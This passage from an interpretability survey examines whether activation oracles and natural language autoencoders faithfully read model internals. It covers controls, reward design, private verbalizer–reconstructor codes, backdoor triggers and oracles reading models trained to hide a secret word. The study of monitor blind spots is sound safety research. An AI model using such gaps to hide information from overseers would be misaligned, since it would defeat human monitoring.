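Another solution is to withhold the question from the explainer. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the explainer turns an activation into text under one fixed instruction, and that text later helps to answer the question. This rules out cues from the question, but the explainer can still reconstruct the input text or add its own knowledge.

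### A benchmark that needs no activations

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They used two kinds of explainer to test whether common benchmarks require such information. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a language model that has not been fine-tuned for the task and has the model complete a phrase such as "the official currency of". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, fine-tunes the language model on questions about activations and gives it the activations of every token.

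The benchmark had six tasks, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the original text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

So a high score on this benchmark is not evidence of privileged information. But LIT must still have used the activations to identify which country or athlete the question was about, because it was never given the text.

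They then tested whether text inversion could account for LIT's score by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer 15 activations. Given the activations of every token, it reproduced the text almost word for word. Given only the last token's activation, it usually kept the structure but lost the details, for example turning a 2005 move to Pizza Hut Park into a 2005 move to the Emirates Stadium. An ordinary Llama model that read the full reconstructions averaged 64% on the six tasks, against 61% for LIT on the same layer, though LIT remained ahead on the two tasks about athletes. An explainer could therefore get most of this score by inverting the text, but the experiment doesn't show that LIT worked this way.

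### Facts that the explainer cannot know

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained target models on made-up biographies and interviews, then took activations from the sentence "My name is" followed by a person's name. The explainers had not seen the biographies.

They made three versions of this dataset, PersonaQA. In the original, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, all names and facts are invented, as with Gravos Brixuna from Veloria. The table gives accuracy with Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

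| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when a name was enough to guess the facts. The clearest evidence comes from countries in the shuffled version, where 3% of LIT's answers matched the country the target model had learned and 94% matched the country from the original version. LIT had apparently read the name from the activations and guessed the country from the name.

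Patchscopes' 12% on the shuffled version came mostly from sports and board games and was probably luck. Patchscopes inserts the activation at each of the explainer's layers in turn, and an answer counts as correct if it appears in any of the outputs. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama model the same number of attempts without activations, it reached 19% on each attribute, compared with 24% and 27% for Patchscopes.

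The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target model had learned these facts, and when asked directly it recalled between 50% and 92% of them, depending on the attribute. But it may not retrieve a person's favourite food while processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna", in which case the activations would lack the fact. In a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute, linear probes averaged 25% on people they had not been trained on. Random guessing among ten answers would give 10%, and always choosing the most common answer could give more, so the activations seem to hold some of this information, but perhaps not much.

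Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the explainer had information about the invented people that the target model lacked. LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. They argue that faithful explainers would have scored 0. An explainer that has learned the ten possible answers will sometimes guess correctly, though, and Patchscopes gets many attempts. Even allowing for this, the scores are too high to be evidence about the target model, which had none of this information.

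In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded with their own shuffled dataset. They trained their oracles on a wider range of tasks, using activations from the original models, and then applied the oracles to copies of those models that had learned the shuffled facts. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to about 14% for the open models' oracles, and was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The maximum possible score is unclear because there were too few examples of each attribute to train a probe, and because target models that answered open questions with over 80% accuracy were near chance on yes-or-no versions. The result suggests that explainers can recover some facts they could not have learned in training, though not reliably.

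Models trained to keep a word secret provide stronger evidence. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of each of four base models, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". All three copies read the same prompts, which contained none of the words. The NLAs, trained only on the base models, named the word concealed by the copy they were reading at 12% to 25% of the tokens in these prompts, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this, since the text was identical, and neither can the NLA's own knowledge. But training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave an unusually strong signal in its activations, so facts in ordinary models may be harder to recover.

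### Activation oracles on safety tasks

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested Karvonen and colleagues' public oracles on less artificial problems, mostly with Qwen3-32B as the target. The conference version is *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026). Many of the oracles' answers were too vague to be wrong, and in one set of tests a language model classified 49.4% as generic. Other answers were specific but false. When the target model was working on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

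The first task was to detect sycophantic reasoning. The researchers found moral dilemmas where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen's answer from A to B. With the hint, Qwen's reasoning justified B without mentioning the user. Given activations from the whole response, the oracle separated 10 prompts with hints from 10 without at an AUC of 0.60 (the post's summary gives about 0.55). A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers consider this score too high because they tested the probe on its own training data. The probe may also have detected that the reasoning favoured B, rather than that the user had influenced it. If each prompt supplied one response, the oracle's AUC has a standard error of about 0.13, so the test is too small to show whether the oracle is useless or fairly good.

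The puzzles with missing information provide a better control. The complete version of one puzzle, for example, gives a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete version gives only its floor area. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", from responses to the complete puzzles and inserted them into responses to the incomplete ones, so the oracle received activations from identical tokens in different contexts. It said information was missing in 59% of cases for the complete puzzles and 57% for the incomplete ones, and it gave the same answer in both contexts for 53 of the 54 phrases. It correctly identified what was missing at most once. The oracle was evidently not using any difference between the two contexts, but no one trained a probe to test whether the activations contained such a difference.

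The same gap affects a simpler test in which the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even for 1 + 1. The right number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidate answers, but the researchers didn't check. The activations also may not have held the answer yet.

For backtracking, the researchers collected about 2,300 points where Qwen stopped and changed course, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. In 15 cases, they then edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen backtracked for a different reason, but kept the tokens given to the oracle the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before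 those tokens. The oracle had therefore read something from the activations, but possibly only the nearby text.

The last task concerned facts about Falun Gong, Tiananmen and the Uyghurs that Chinese models have learned but conceal. An oracle built from Qwen has learned the same facts. It detected censorship in five of nine checks with activations and in seven of nine without them. A plain copy of Qwen given the conversation detected it in five. Training seems to have weakened the oracle's own censorship, so its answers in this test are not evidence about the activations.

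The oracles did show some signal in other tests:

- The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the model's activations. The oracle mentioned adventure and the sea, while a language model reading the nearly unchanged output noticed nothing.
- When choosing among four reasons for backtracking, the oracle was right 66% of the time and a language model that saw the same tokens 47%. With only 15 questions, the difference is about three answers.
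- The oracle predicted the next and previous tokens in the model's reasoning better than a language model did from the same tokens (F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.45, against 0.30 and 0.20).

The pirate test is the most convincing, because neither the question nor the text mentioned pirates or the sea. In the other two tests, the language model was at a disadvantage because it saw only a few tokens, while the activations at those tokens can carry information from everything before them.

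### Are the limits due to training?

Jakkli and colleagues conclude that the limitations "likely reflect the training distribution and methods rather than a fundamental ceiling." Their experiments provide little support for this conclusion. To show that training caused the limitations, they would need evidence that the activations held the answers or that better training helped. They trained a probe only for sycophancy, and its score is unreliable.

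In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained new oracles on better questions, on the target model's own reasoning and on activations from several layers. The average score on their tests, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The answers became less vague and contained fewer false details. The new oracles also did significantly better on a test with identical tokens from different contexts, which resembles the missing-information task. At least some of the original failures therefore came from the explainer rather than from missing information in the activations.

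The backtracking results probably also suffered because the oracle read too few activations. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues scored the original oracle's answers at 1.26 out of 5 when it read activations from only the last token, and 2.10 when it read them from the last 50 tokens. With 50, it did better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text, so simple text inversion is a less likely explanation for its answers.

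The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. Bauer and colleagues attribute the earlier near-chance result to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". On their version of the task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83 when they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". This tendency doesn't fully explain the earlier result, since Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC.

Another possibility is that activations contain little information about counterfactual questions, such as whether a hint changed an answer. To test this, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, and had a judge predict the result from an NLA description. Neither longer training nor their improvements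 to the NLA made the judge's predictions more accurate. They suggest that the activations may contain little more information about this. In another study they cite, several activation-based methods predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a reader of the transcript.

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them. In one early run, a model trained the same way but given the preceding text instead of activations did about as well as an oracle. They don't consider that run strong evidence, but if the result holds across tasks, oracles would offer no advantage for monitoring over reading the text.

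So training probably explains much of the vagueness and some of the insensitivity to context. For arithmetic and sycophancy, it is still unclear how much information the activations contained.

### Four controls

A researcher can run these checks on any apparent success, using the same questions and scoring each time.

1. Remove the activation. Run the explainer with only the question, and again with the average activation, because an empty input may disrupt it for unrelated reasons. If the score doesn't change, the explainer's knowledge or the question's wording is enough, and the success is no evidence about the activation. A drop in both runs suggests that the activation contributed something, though this may only be the topic.

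2. Swap in an activation from another input with a different correct answer. If the explainer keeps its first answer, it isn't using the relevant part of the activation. If its answer changes to match the new activation, it is reading something from it. To find out whether this is more than nearby text, take both activations from the same tokens in different contexts. An explainer that passes this test may still be recovering earlier text, as in the backtracking edits. If two versions of the model with different knowledge read exactly the same text, as in the secret-word experiment, text inversion can't explain a difference in the answers.

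3. Give the same text to a plain model. It should be the model that the explainer started from, and it should receive all the text up to the token where the activation came from. If it does as well as the explainer, the task doesn't require privileged information, although the explainer may still have used some. If the explainer does better, its advantage may come from the activation or from skills it learned in training. Training the plain model on the same questions, with text in place of activations, makes the second explanation less likely.

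4. Choose facts that the explainer cannot know. Invented or shuffled facts work if the researcher teaches them only to the target model and keeps them out of the prompt and the question. A score clearly above guessing then shows that the explainer got the facts from the activation. A score at chance is ambiguous, because the target model may not have retrieved the fact at that token, or the explainer may be unable to express an unfamiliar answer. A probe trained on the same activations can help decide between these explanations, if there are enough examples of each answer to train it.

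## Measure what a text description and its reader can carry

If a trained decoder recovers a property from the activation but the explainer still scores badly, the verbalizer may have left the property out of its description or got it wrong. Or the description may contain the property, but the reader may have missed it. We call this reader the judge. It is usually a language model that answers a question from the description.

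### Two ceiling experiments

To test the judge, a researcher can give it correct descriptions written from known facts instead of the verbalizer's output. The score shows how well the judge can find the answer in text that is known to contain it. Because this test doesn't use the activation, a good score is no evidence that the activation holds the property.

The correct descriptions should resemble real ones in length and style. A judge that can use the statement "the author is in her thirties" on its own may miss it in the middle of four paragraphs of guesses about genre and syntax. One solution is to take a real description, replace whatever it contains about the author's age with a correct statement, and leave the rest unchanged. Also testing the judge on the correct statement alone shows how much the surrounding text reduces the judge's accuracy.

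The judge should not see the source text, or it could answer from that. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, withhold the text and also check whether the judge is guessing from the topic. They compare its answer with the one it gives after reading a description of a closely related text. Take "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question of who lent the book. The score is

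log [ p(right answer | description of this text) / p(right answer | description of the related text) ]

A description that mentions only that someone lent a book scores 0, and one that identifies the lender scores above 0.

A researcher can test the verbalizer by drawing many descriptions of the same activation and keeping the best. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so a property missing from one description may appear in another. If the property appears much more often than guessing would explain, the verbalizer can read it and put it into words, but usually doesn't.

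The comparison with guessing is essential. With three possible answers, a judge that guesses separately from each of ten descriptions will be right at least once with probability

1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

A better test lets the judge answer "not stated" and is also run on descriptions of other activations. Suppose 12% of descriptions of the right activation clearly state the correct age group, compared with 2% of descriptions of other activations. If these rates are the same for every activation, at least one of ten descriptions will state the correct group in 72% of cases for the right activation and 18% for other activations.

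This gives only an upper bound, because the researcher needs to know the answer to pick the best description. When the answer is unknown, the judge can read all the descriptions together, as it did in Bazzani and Mossing's comparison of descriptions with source texts. Keeping only the description that best reconstructs the activation is riskier. In Hu and Greenblatt's test, the best of ten imitations, all written without any activation, reconstructed the original activation as well as the real description did.

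### Dividing a score gap among the stages

In an invented example, writers belong to three equally common age groups, so guessing is right 33% of the time. A judge that reads the explainer's descriptions picks the right group 45% of the time. A probe on the same activations is right 80% of the time, and the judge is right 90% of the time when it reads correct descriptions.

Let p be the share of descriptions that point to the right group, and r the judge's accuracy on correct descriptions. Assume that the judge misreads wrong descriptions as often as correct ones, and that its mistakes fall equally on the other two groups. Then

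score = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − r)/2

If the descriptions passed on everything the probe recovers, p would be 0.8 and the score would be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

The real score is 45%, so the descriptions account for 28 points of the shortfall. Solving the formula for p gives 0.47, which means fewer than half of the descriptions point to the right group.

Now suppose the judge is right only 50% of the time with correct descriptions and nothing else changes. Descriptions that passed on everything the probe recovers would then score

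0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45

This is exactly the observed score. The verbalizer may be doing as well as the probe, and the judge may be losing the information.

| Where the points go | Judge 90% right on correct descriptions | Judge 50% right on correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Not recovered by the probe (100% to 80%) | 20 | 20 |
| Lost by the judge | 7 | 35 |
| Lost in the description | 28 | 0 |
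| Total shortfall (100% to 45%) | 55 | 55 |

An auditor who had only the 45% and 80% figures would have blamed the verbalizer in both cases. When the judge is the problem, the easiest fix is to run a better judge on the saved descriptions. If the score rises to nearly 80%, the descriptions already contained the information.

The 20 points above the probe's score remain unexplained. The activation may lack the information, some labels may be wrong, or a better decoder may exist. The division of points also depends a little on the order of the substitutions. With perfect descriptions, the 90% judge would lose 10 points instead of 7. Two of the three extra points would be lost because the judge would have more correct descriptions to misread, and the third because it could no longer turn a wrong description into a right answer by accident.

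The same test would help interpret Claude Opus 4.6's Classification score, which stopped at 86%. If the judge scored about 88% on correct descriptions, the NLA would be close to the limit of the test. If the judge scored 99%, its errors could explain very little of the gap between 86% and 100%. Lek and colleagues built their own set of 12 classification tasks, on which the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models scored between 79.4% and 85.7%. The Claude NLAs scored in about the same range on Anthropic's tasks. Faults shared by the judges or datasets could explain why such different models scored similarly, but so could coincidence.

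### What reconstruction rewards

Training rewards a verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation. Including a fact that would help the judge therefore brings no reward unless the fact also helps with the reconstruction.

Bazzani and Mossing saw signs of this conflict during training. All their test scores rose in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for identifying a book's historical period and for maths problems, where the judge looked for a plausible solution method in the description. The target model did not change during training, so later verbalizers probably left out information about the books that earlier ones had reported. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced details useful to an auditor with details more useful for reconstruction.

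Lek and colleagues show that some true information earns no reward at all, even with a perfect reconstructor. Let H be an activation scaled to length 1, and let u be the reconstructor's answer, also of length 1. The squared distance between them is

‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2H·u = 2 − 2H·u

The reconstructor sees only the text z, and many activations may lead the verbalizer to write that same text. Let μ(z) be the mean of those activations, weighted by how often each produces z. The expected loss is then

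2 − 2μ(z)·u

The reconstructor can make this as small as possible by pointing u in the same direction as μ(z), which gives

best expected loss = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

So the best possible loss depends only on the length of the mean. If all the compatible activations are identical, the mean has length 1 and the best possible loss is 0. If they cancel out, the mean has length 0 and the loss is 2, whatever the reconstructor outputs.

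In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Suppose it points right, and the verbalizer correctly describes it as horizontal. The table adds two other true descriptions for comparison.

| Description | Compatible activations | Mean | Best expected loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 bits |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 bit |
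| "Right or up" | Right, up | (½, ½) | 0.59 | 1 bit |
| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 bits |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" give the same amount of information, since each rules out half the possibilities. But "horizontal" gets no reward, while "right or up" gets most of the available reward because the two activations it fits do not cancel out.

These four directions are the corners of the square in the XOR example, rotated and rescaled, and "horizontal" is the XOR property. A linear probe fitted by logistic regression couldn't detect this property either. So if such a probe succeeds where an NLA fails, this blind spot is probably not the cause. A property that the probe can read shifts the mean activation, and describing it will almost always increase the reward, though perhaps by too little to affect training.

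The formula also shows why a false description can earn full reward. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "left" for activations that point right, and "right" for those that point left. Each text still identifies a single activation, so once the reconstructor has learned the swap, the loss is 0 even though every description is false.

### Flow-NLA

To reward information that leaves the mean unchanged, Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a different task. Their method, Flow-NLA, asks it to remove noise from the activation with the help of the description:

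1. They standardise the activation to get x and mix it with random noise ε, so that x_t = a·x + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1. A small a means that little of the activation remains.
2. The reconstructor receives the noisy activation, the noise level and the description, and learns to predict a·ε − b·x. This prediction also gives an estimate ε̂ of the noise.
3. The verbalizer earns more reward when the description makes the noise easier to identify:

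reward = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here λ is log(a²/b²), and the integral runs from −8, which is nearly pure noise, to 8, which is nearly pure signal.

Suppose noise has moved the right-pointing activation to a point halfway between right and up. If we ignore the two more distant directions, the best guess without a description is (½, ½), which has a squared error of ½. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best guess becomes (1, 0) and the error falls to zero. With ideal denoising, the total reward over all noise levels is about log 2 higher for this description than for an uninformative one, which is the 1 bit it contains. In general, the reward is the part of a lower bound on the activation's log-probability that depends on the description.

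Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs for three open models with both kinds of reward. One judge split each description into claims and checked them against the source text. Assertion risk is the share of claims that the text contradicts or does not support. Another judge counted writing defects, such as unfinished or contradictory sentences.

| Model | NLA | Classification | Picks true continuation from ten | Assertion risk | Writing defects per description |
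|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Retrained | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Released | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Retrained | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Retrained | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

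The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful to the judge as the retrained NLA's and contained fewer unsupported claims. Flow-NLA did better for Gemma and worse for Qwen and Apertus when the judge had to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

Most of the improvement comes from preventing a decline. With the ordinary reward, assertion risk rose by up to 11 points after the warm start, while with Flow-NLA it stayed near its starting level or below. Even so, the text does not support 61% to 73% of the claims in the final descriptions. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording if it helps predict the activation. They also rely on automated judges, and other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

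For the last 50 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing had a judge with access to the source text reward true claims and penalise false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts added to the activations. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek and colleagues are concerned that such supervision could also bias descriptions away from what the activation itself contains.

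### Useful descriptions with mostly false claims

All four released NLAs that Lek and colleagues tested had an assertion risk above 75%, including those for the larger models Gemma 3 27B (76.3%) and Llama 3.3 70B (76.4%). Yet a judge that read only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

One of their examples suggests how this is possible. The source text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name. The NLA's description gives three wrong versions of the real name: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. But it correctly conveys that the text gives someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames resemble the right one. A judge using this description could do very well at choosing among continuations but would fail if asked for the name.

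Assertion risk probably overstates how much of a description is false, because it measures support in the source text and could count a true claim about what the model expects to come next as unsupported. It also treats a wrong name and a wrong topic alike. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text supported 64% of the claims about themes from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. They also found that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

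Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while Lek and colleagues saw more unsupported claims as reconstruction improved. In the replication on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims that were plausible given the source text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. The version with a deliberately false warm start finished with 99.3% implausible claims, although its FVE was only 0.02 lower. Some of that FVE may have come from the few true details. Even the false warm-start examples usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

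*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether a true description of an activation can be distinguished from a slightly false one. It uses a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and treats the NLA's own descriptions as true. Another model writes alternative versions of each description with a single claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The reconstructor turns every version into a vector, and the test selects the version whose vector is closest to the real activation.

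The original description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat rivals with one changed claim in 60.2% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes chance. On average, changing a claim moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the activation, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further, about 30 times as much.

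This test assumes that the original descriptions are true, which is a serious weakness. Lek and colleagues found an assertion risk of 92.6% for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, with no reason to expect the original to win. The result still shows that a good reconstruction gives a monitor very little information about any single claim, but it doesn't show how well the reconstructor would do with claims known to be true.

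Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sorted claims by truth before testing them. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor is responding to closeness rather than truth, since a false claim about a similar topic moves the vector to nearly the right place. They also point out that the deleted claims were all about the input text. The test therefore can't show whether the reconstructor is sensitive to false claims about what the model intends.

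Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference to the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto concludes that most of the specific facts are absent from the activation, partly because a probe recovered them about a third as well as it recovered the general subject. If so, their loss is an information limit, and the verbalizer produces made-up details in their place. But the probe's weak result can't establish absence, and Dingeto also reports that the model's own output stage picks up such details in late layers.

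Dingeto built small artificial datasets with known contents by filling slots in fixed templates. Probes recovered some slots from the activations with 55% to 72% accuracy, but the verbalizers stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Dingeto calls this a readout gap, as opposed to a storage gap, where the activation lacks the content. In our terms, the readout gap is an explainer bottleneck.

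### Codes that only the reconstructor understands

A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, in which some wording carries information that only the reconstructor would find. A judge would then miss the information even though the text contains it.

If the information were hidden in a description's exact wording, rewriting the description without changing its meaning would destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the text, reordering its bullet points and translating it into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* similarly reports that a paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction 2.1% of the way to a different activation's description, while shuffling the same words moved it 15.2%.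 About 5% of paraphrases moved it more than 25%, and no one could tell which ones by reading them.

Private codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs on Dingeto's artificial datasets. The verbalizer filled some slots with false words, and the reconstruction depended on those words. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. Changing a word in one of these slots had affected the reconstruction 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but did so only 8% to 23% of the time with the new one, while true words remained important. A weaker reconstructor would have done worse with both kinds of words, so the false words must have depended on a convention between the verbalizer and its original reconstructor.

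These findings are compatible, because a paraphrase test can miss this kind of code. A faithful paraphrase of "the object is a mirror" still mentions a mirror, even if the object was a lamp and the pair has learned to use "mirror" for lamps. The tests on released NLAs are therefore good evidence against codes in phrasing, but weaker evidence against codes made of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a rewrite that removed contradictory claims, which lowered FVE substantially. They expected a loss because the rewrite removes information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some of that information may have come from false claims.

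### Information that resists description

An activation may contain information that the verbalizer cannot express in text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility for a model with a backdoor, which may be unable to name its own trigger. The verbalizer starts as a copy of that model, so it could also be unable to name the trigger.

The ceiling experiments can distinguish an explainer bottleneck from missing information. Suppose a researcher plants an unusual phrase as a trigger and collects activations with and without it. If a probe separates the two groups, the activations contain information about the trigger. The researcher can also easily write a description that names the phrase, and a judge will probably understand it. If a hundred descriptions from the verbalizer never mention the phrase, the verbalizer is failing to put this part of the activation into words, which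 is an explainer bottleneck. If the activations lacked information about the trigger, the researcher's description would work just as well, but the probe would fail.

Other information, such as an activation's exact position along a curve, may have no good description in any language. In that case, the researcher can't write the correct description that the ceiling experiment requires, and a number or a plot would be a better output than a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that NLAs currently can't reveal the geometry of a model's representations.

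The length limit alone does not make any single property impossible to express. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a 500-token text can carry at most

500 × log₂(150,000) ≈ 8,600 bits

and readable English carries far less. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B consists of 3,584 numbers, which take up 57,344 bits at 16 bits each. No description of this length can specify every possible activation exactly. But a yes-or-no property needs only one bit, so if a description omits it, the verbalizer has used the space for something else.

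A description can also omit a property because the reconstructor cannot use the words for it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method whose reader computes a direction from a candidate phrase alone. The method then compares that direction with the activation. One check tests whether the reader preserves the identity of concepts held out of its training. Another swaps the activation while keeping the candidate phrases fixed, to see whether their ranking changes.

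The researcher who planted the backdoor could test an NLA similarly, by giving the reconstructor one description that contains the real trigger and another that replaces it with a different phrase. If, across many examples, the real trigger brings the reconstruction no closer to the activation, then training would not have rewarded the verbalizer for naming it, even if the verbalizer could have.

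## Locate the fault inside the explainer and try to repair it

Sometimes an explainer doesn't report a property even though the activation holds it and a judge could use a correct description of it. The fault is then inside the explainer. Activation oracles and NLAs are neural networks, so researchers can study them with the same probes and interventions they use on target models. Researchers can also try to repair the explainer. If the repaired version reports the property when given the same activations, and its answer came from those activations, the original failure was an explainer bottleneck.

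### Oracles trained on a model with a secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, traced a failure of this kind. They trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies learned to give clues without naming the word, and strict copies also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. Half of the copies trained only on the game, and half trained on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat.

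They then trained activation oracles on the same questions each time, changing only the model that supplied the activations. Each secret-keeping copy could then be read by three kinds of oracle:

- The original oracle had trained on activations from the ordinary Qwen3-8B.
- The same-word oracle had trained on activations from a copy with the same secret word.
- Other-word oracles had trained on activations from copies with different secret words.

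The same-word oracle did worst, even though it has the most experience with the model under investigation. The table shows how often each oracle named the secret word of cooperative copies that had trained only on the game, averaged over the five words. The oracles read layer 18 of the copy's response.

| What the secret-keeping copy was doing | Original oracle | Other-word oracles | Same-word oracle |
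|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking about the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed reply such as "I understand." | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper presents 94%, 71% and 35% as averages over every kind of prompt, but its detailed results match these figures only for hints.

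The other-word oracles also did worse than the original oracle, so training on any secret-keeping copy caused some general damage. Training on the same word added more. The general damage was greatest for the fixed replies, which contain no clues. When a copy gives a hint, an oracle can reconstruct the clues from the activations and use them to guess the word, so much of the other-word oracles' remaining success may be text inversion.

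The effect was much weaker for strict copies. With hints from strict copies that had trained only on the game, the original oracle named the word 44% of the time, the other-word oracles 39% and the same-word oracle 37%. For "wave", the same-word oracle did slightly better than the other-word oracles (29% against 24%) but worse than the original (35%). Mixing ordinary chat into the copies' training also reduced the effect. With hints from cooperative copies trained this way, the original oracle named the word 78% of the time, the other-word oracles 73% and the same-word oracle 66%.

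The same-word oracle may have learned to ignore the secret word because the word was present in every activation it trained on, and so couldn't help it decide between answers. The oracle may also have inherited the tendency to conceal the word. That could happen if an oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, as the paper's main text says, but not if every oracle is a set of added weights on the ordinary Qwen3-8B, as the appendix says. The experiments don't test either explanation directly.

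### Narrowing down the fault

The original oracle's success shows that most of these activations contain the information. It named the word in 68% of cases even when the copy gave a fixed reply, so it did not need clues in the text. It also never named the word when the copy was answering an unrelated question, so it was not just guessing these words regardless of the activation.

To check that the blind spot is specific to a particular word, Bersia and Gaintseva trained a copy with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and gave the same activations to different oracles. The table shows the probability each oracle assigned to each word while the copy gave hints.

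| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on a "leaf" copy | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on a "moon" copy | 0.069 | 0.143 |

The "leaf" oracle lowered the probability of "leaf" by 82% and that of "moon" by only 25%. The "moon" oracle lowered the probability of "moon" by 55% and slightly raised that of "leaf". Since the activations were identical, the difference must come from the oracles.

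The researchers next tested whether information about the word reached the failing oracle at all. They trained linear probes on the oracle's own activations at layer 33 of 36, averaged over the tokens of its answer. With hints, the probes identified which of the five words the target model was hiding about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Only a fifth of the cases involved the oracle's own word, but even if every error fell on that word, the probes would still have identified it about 65% of the time.

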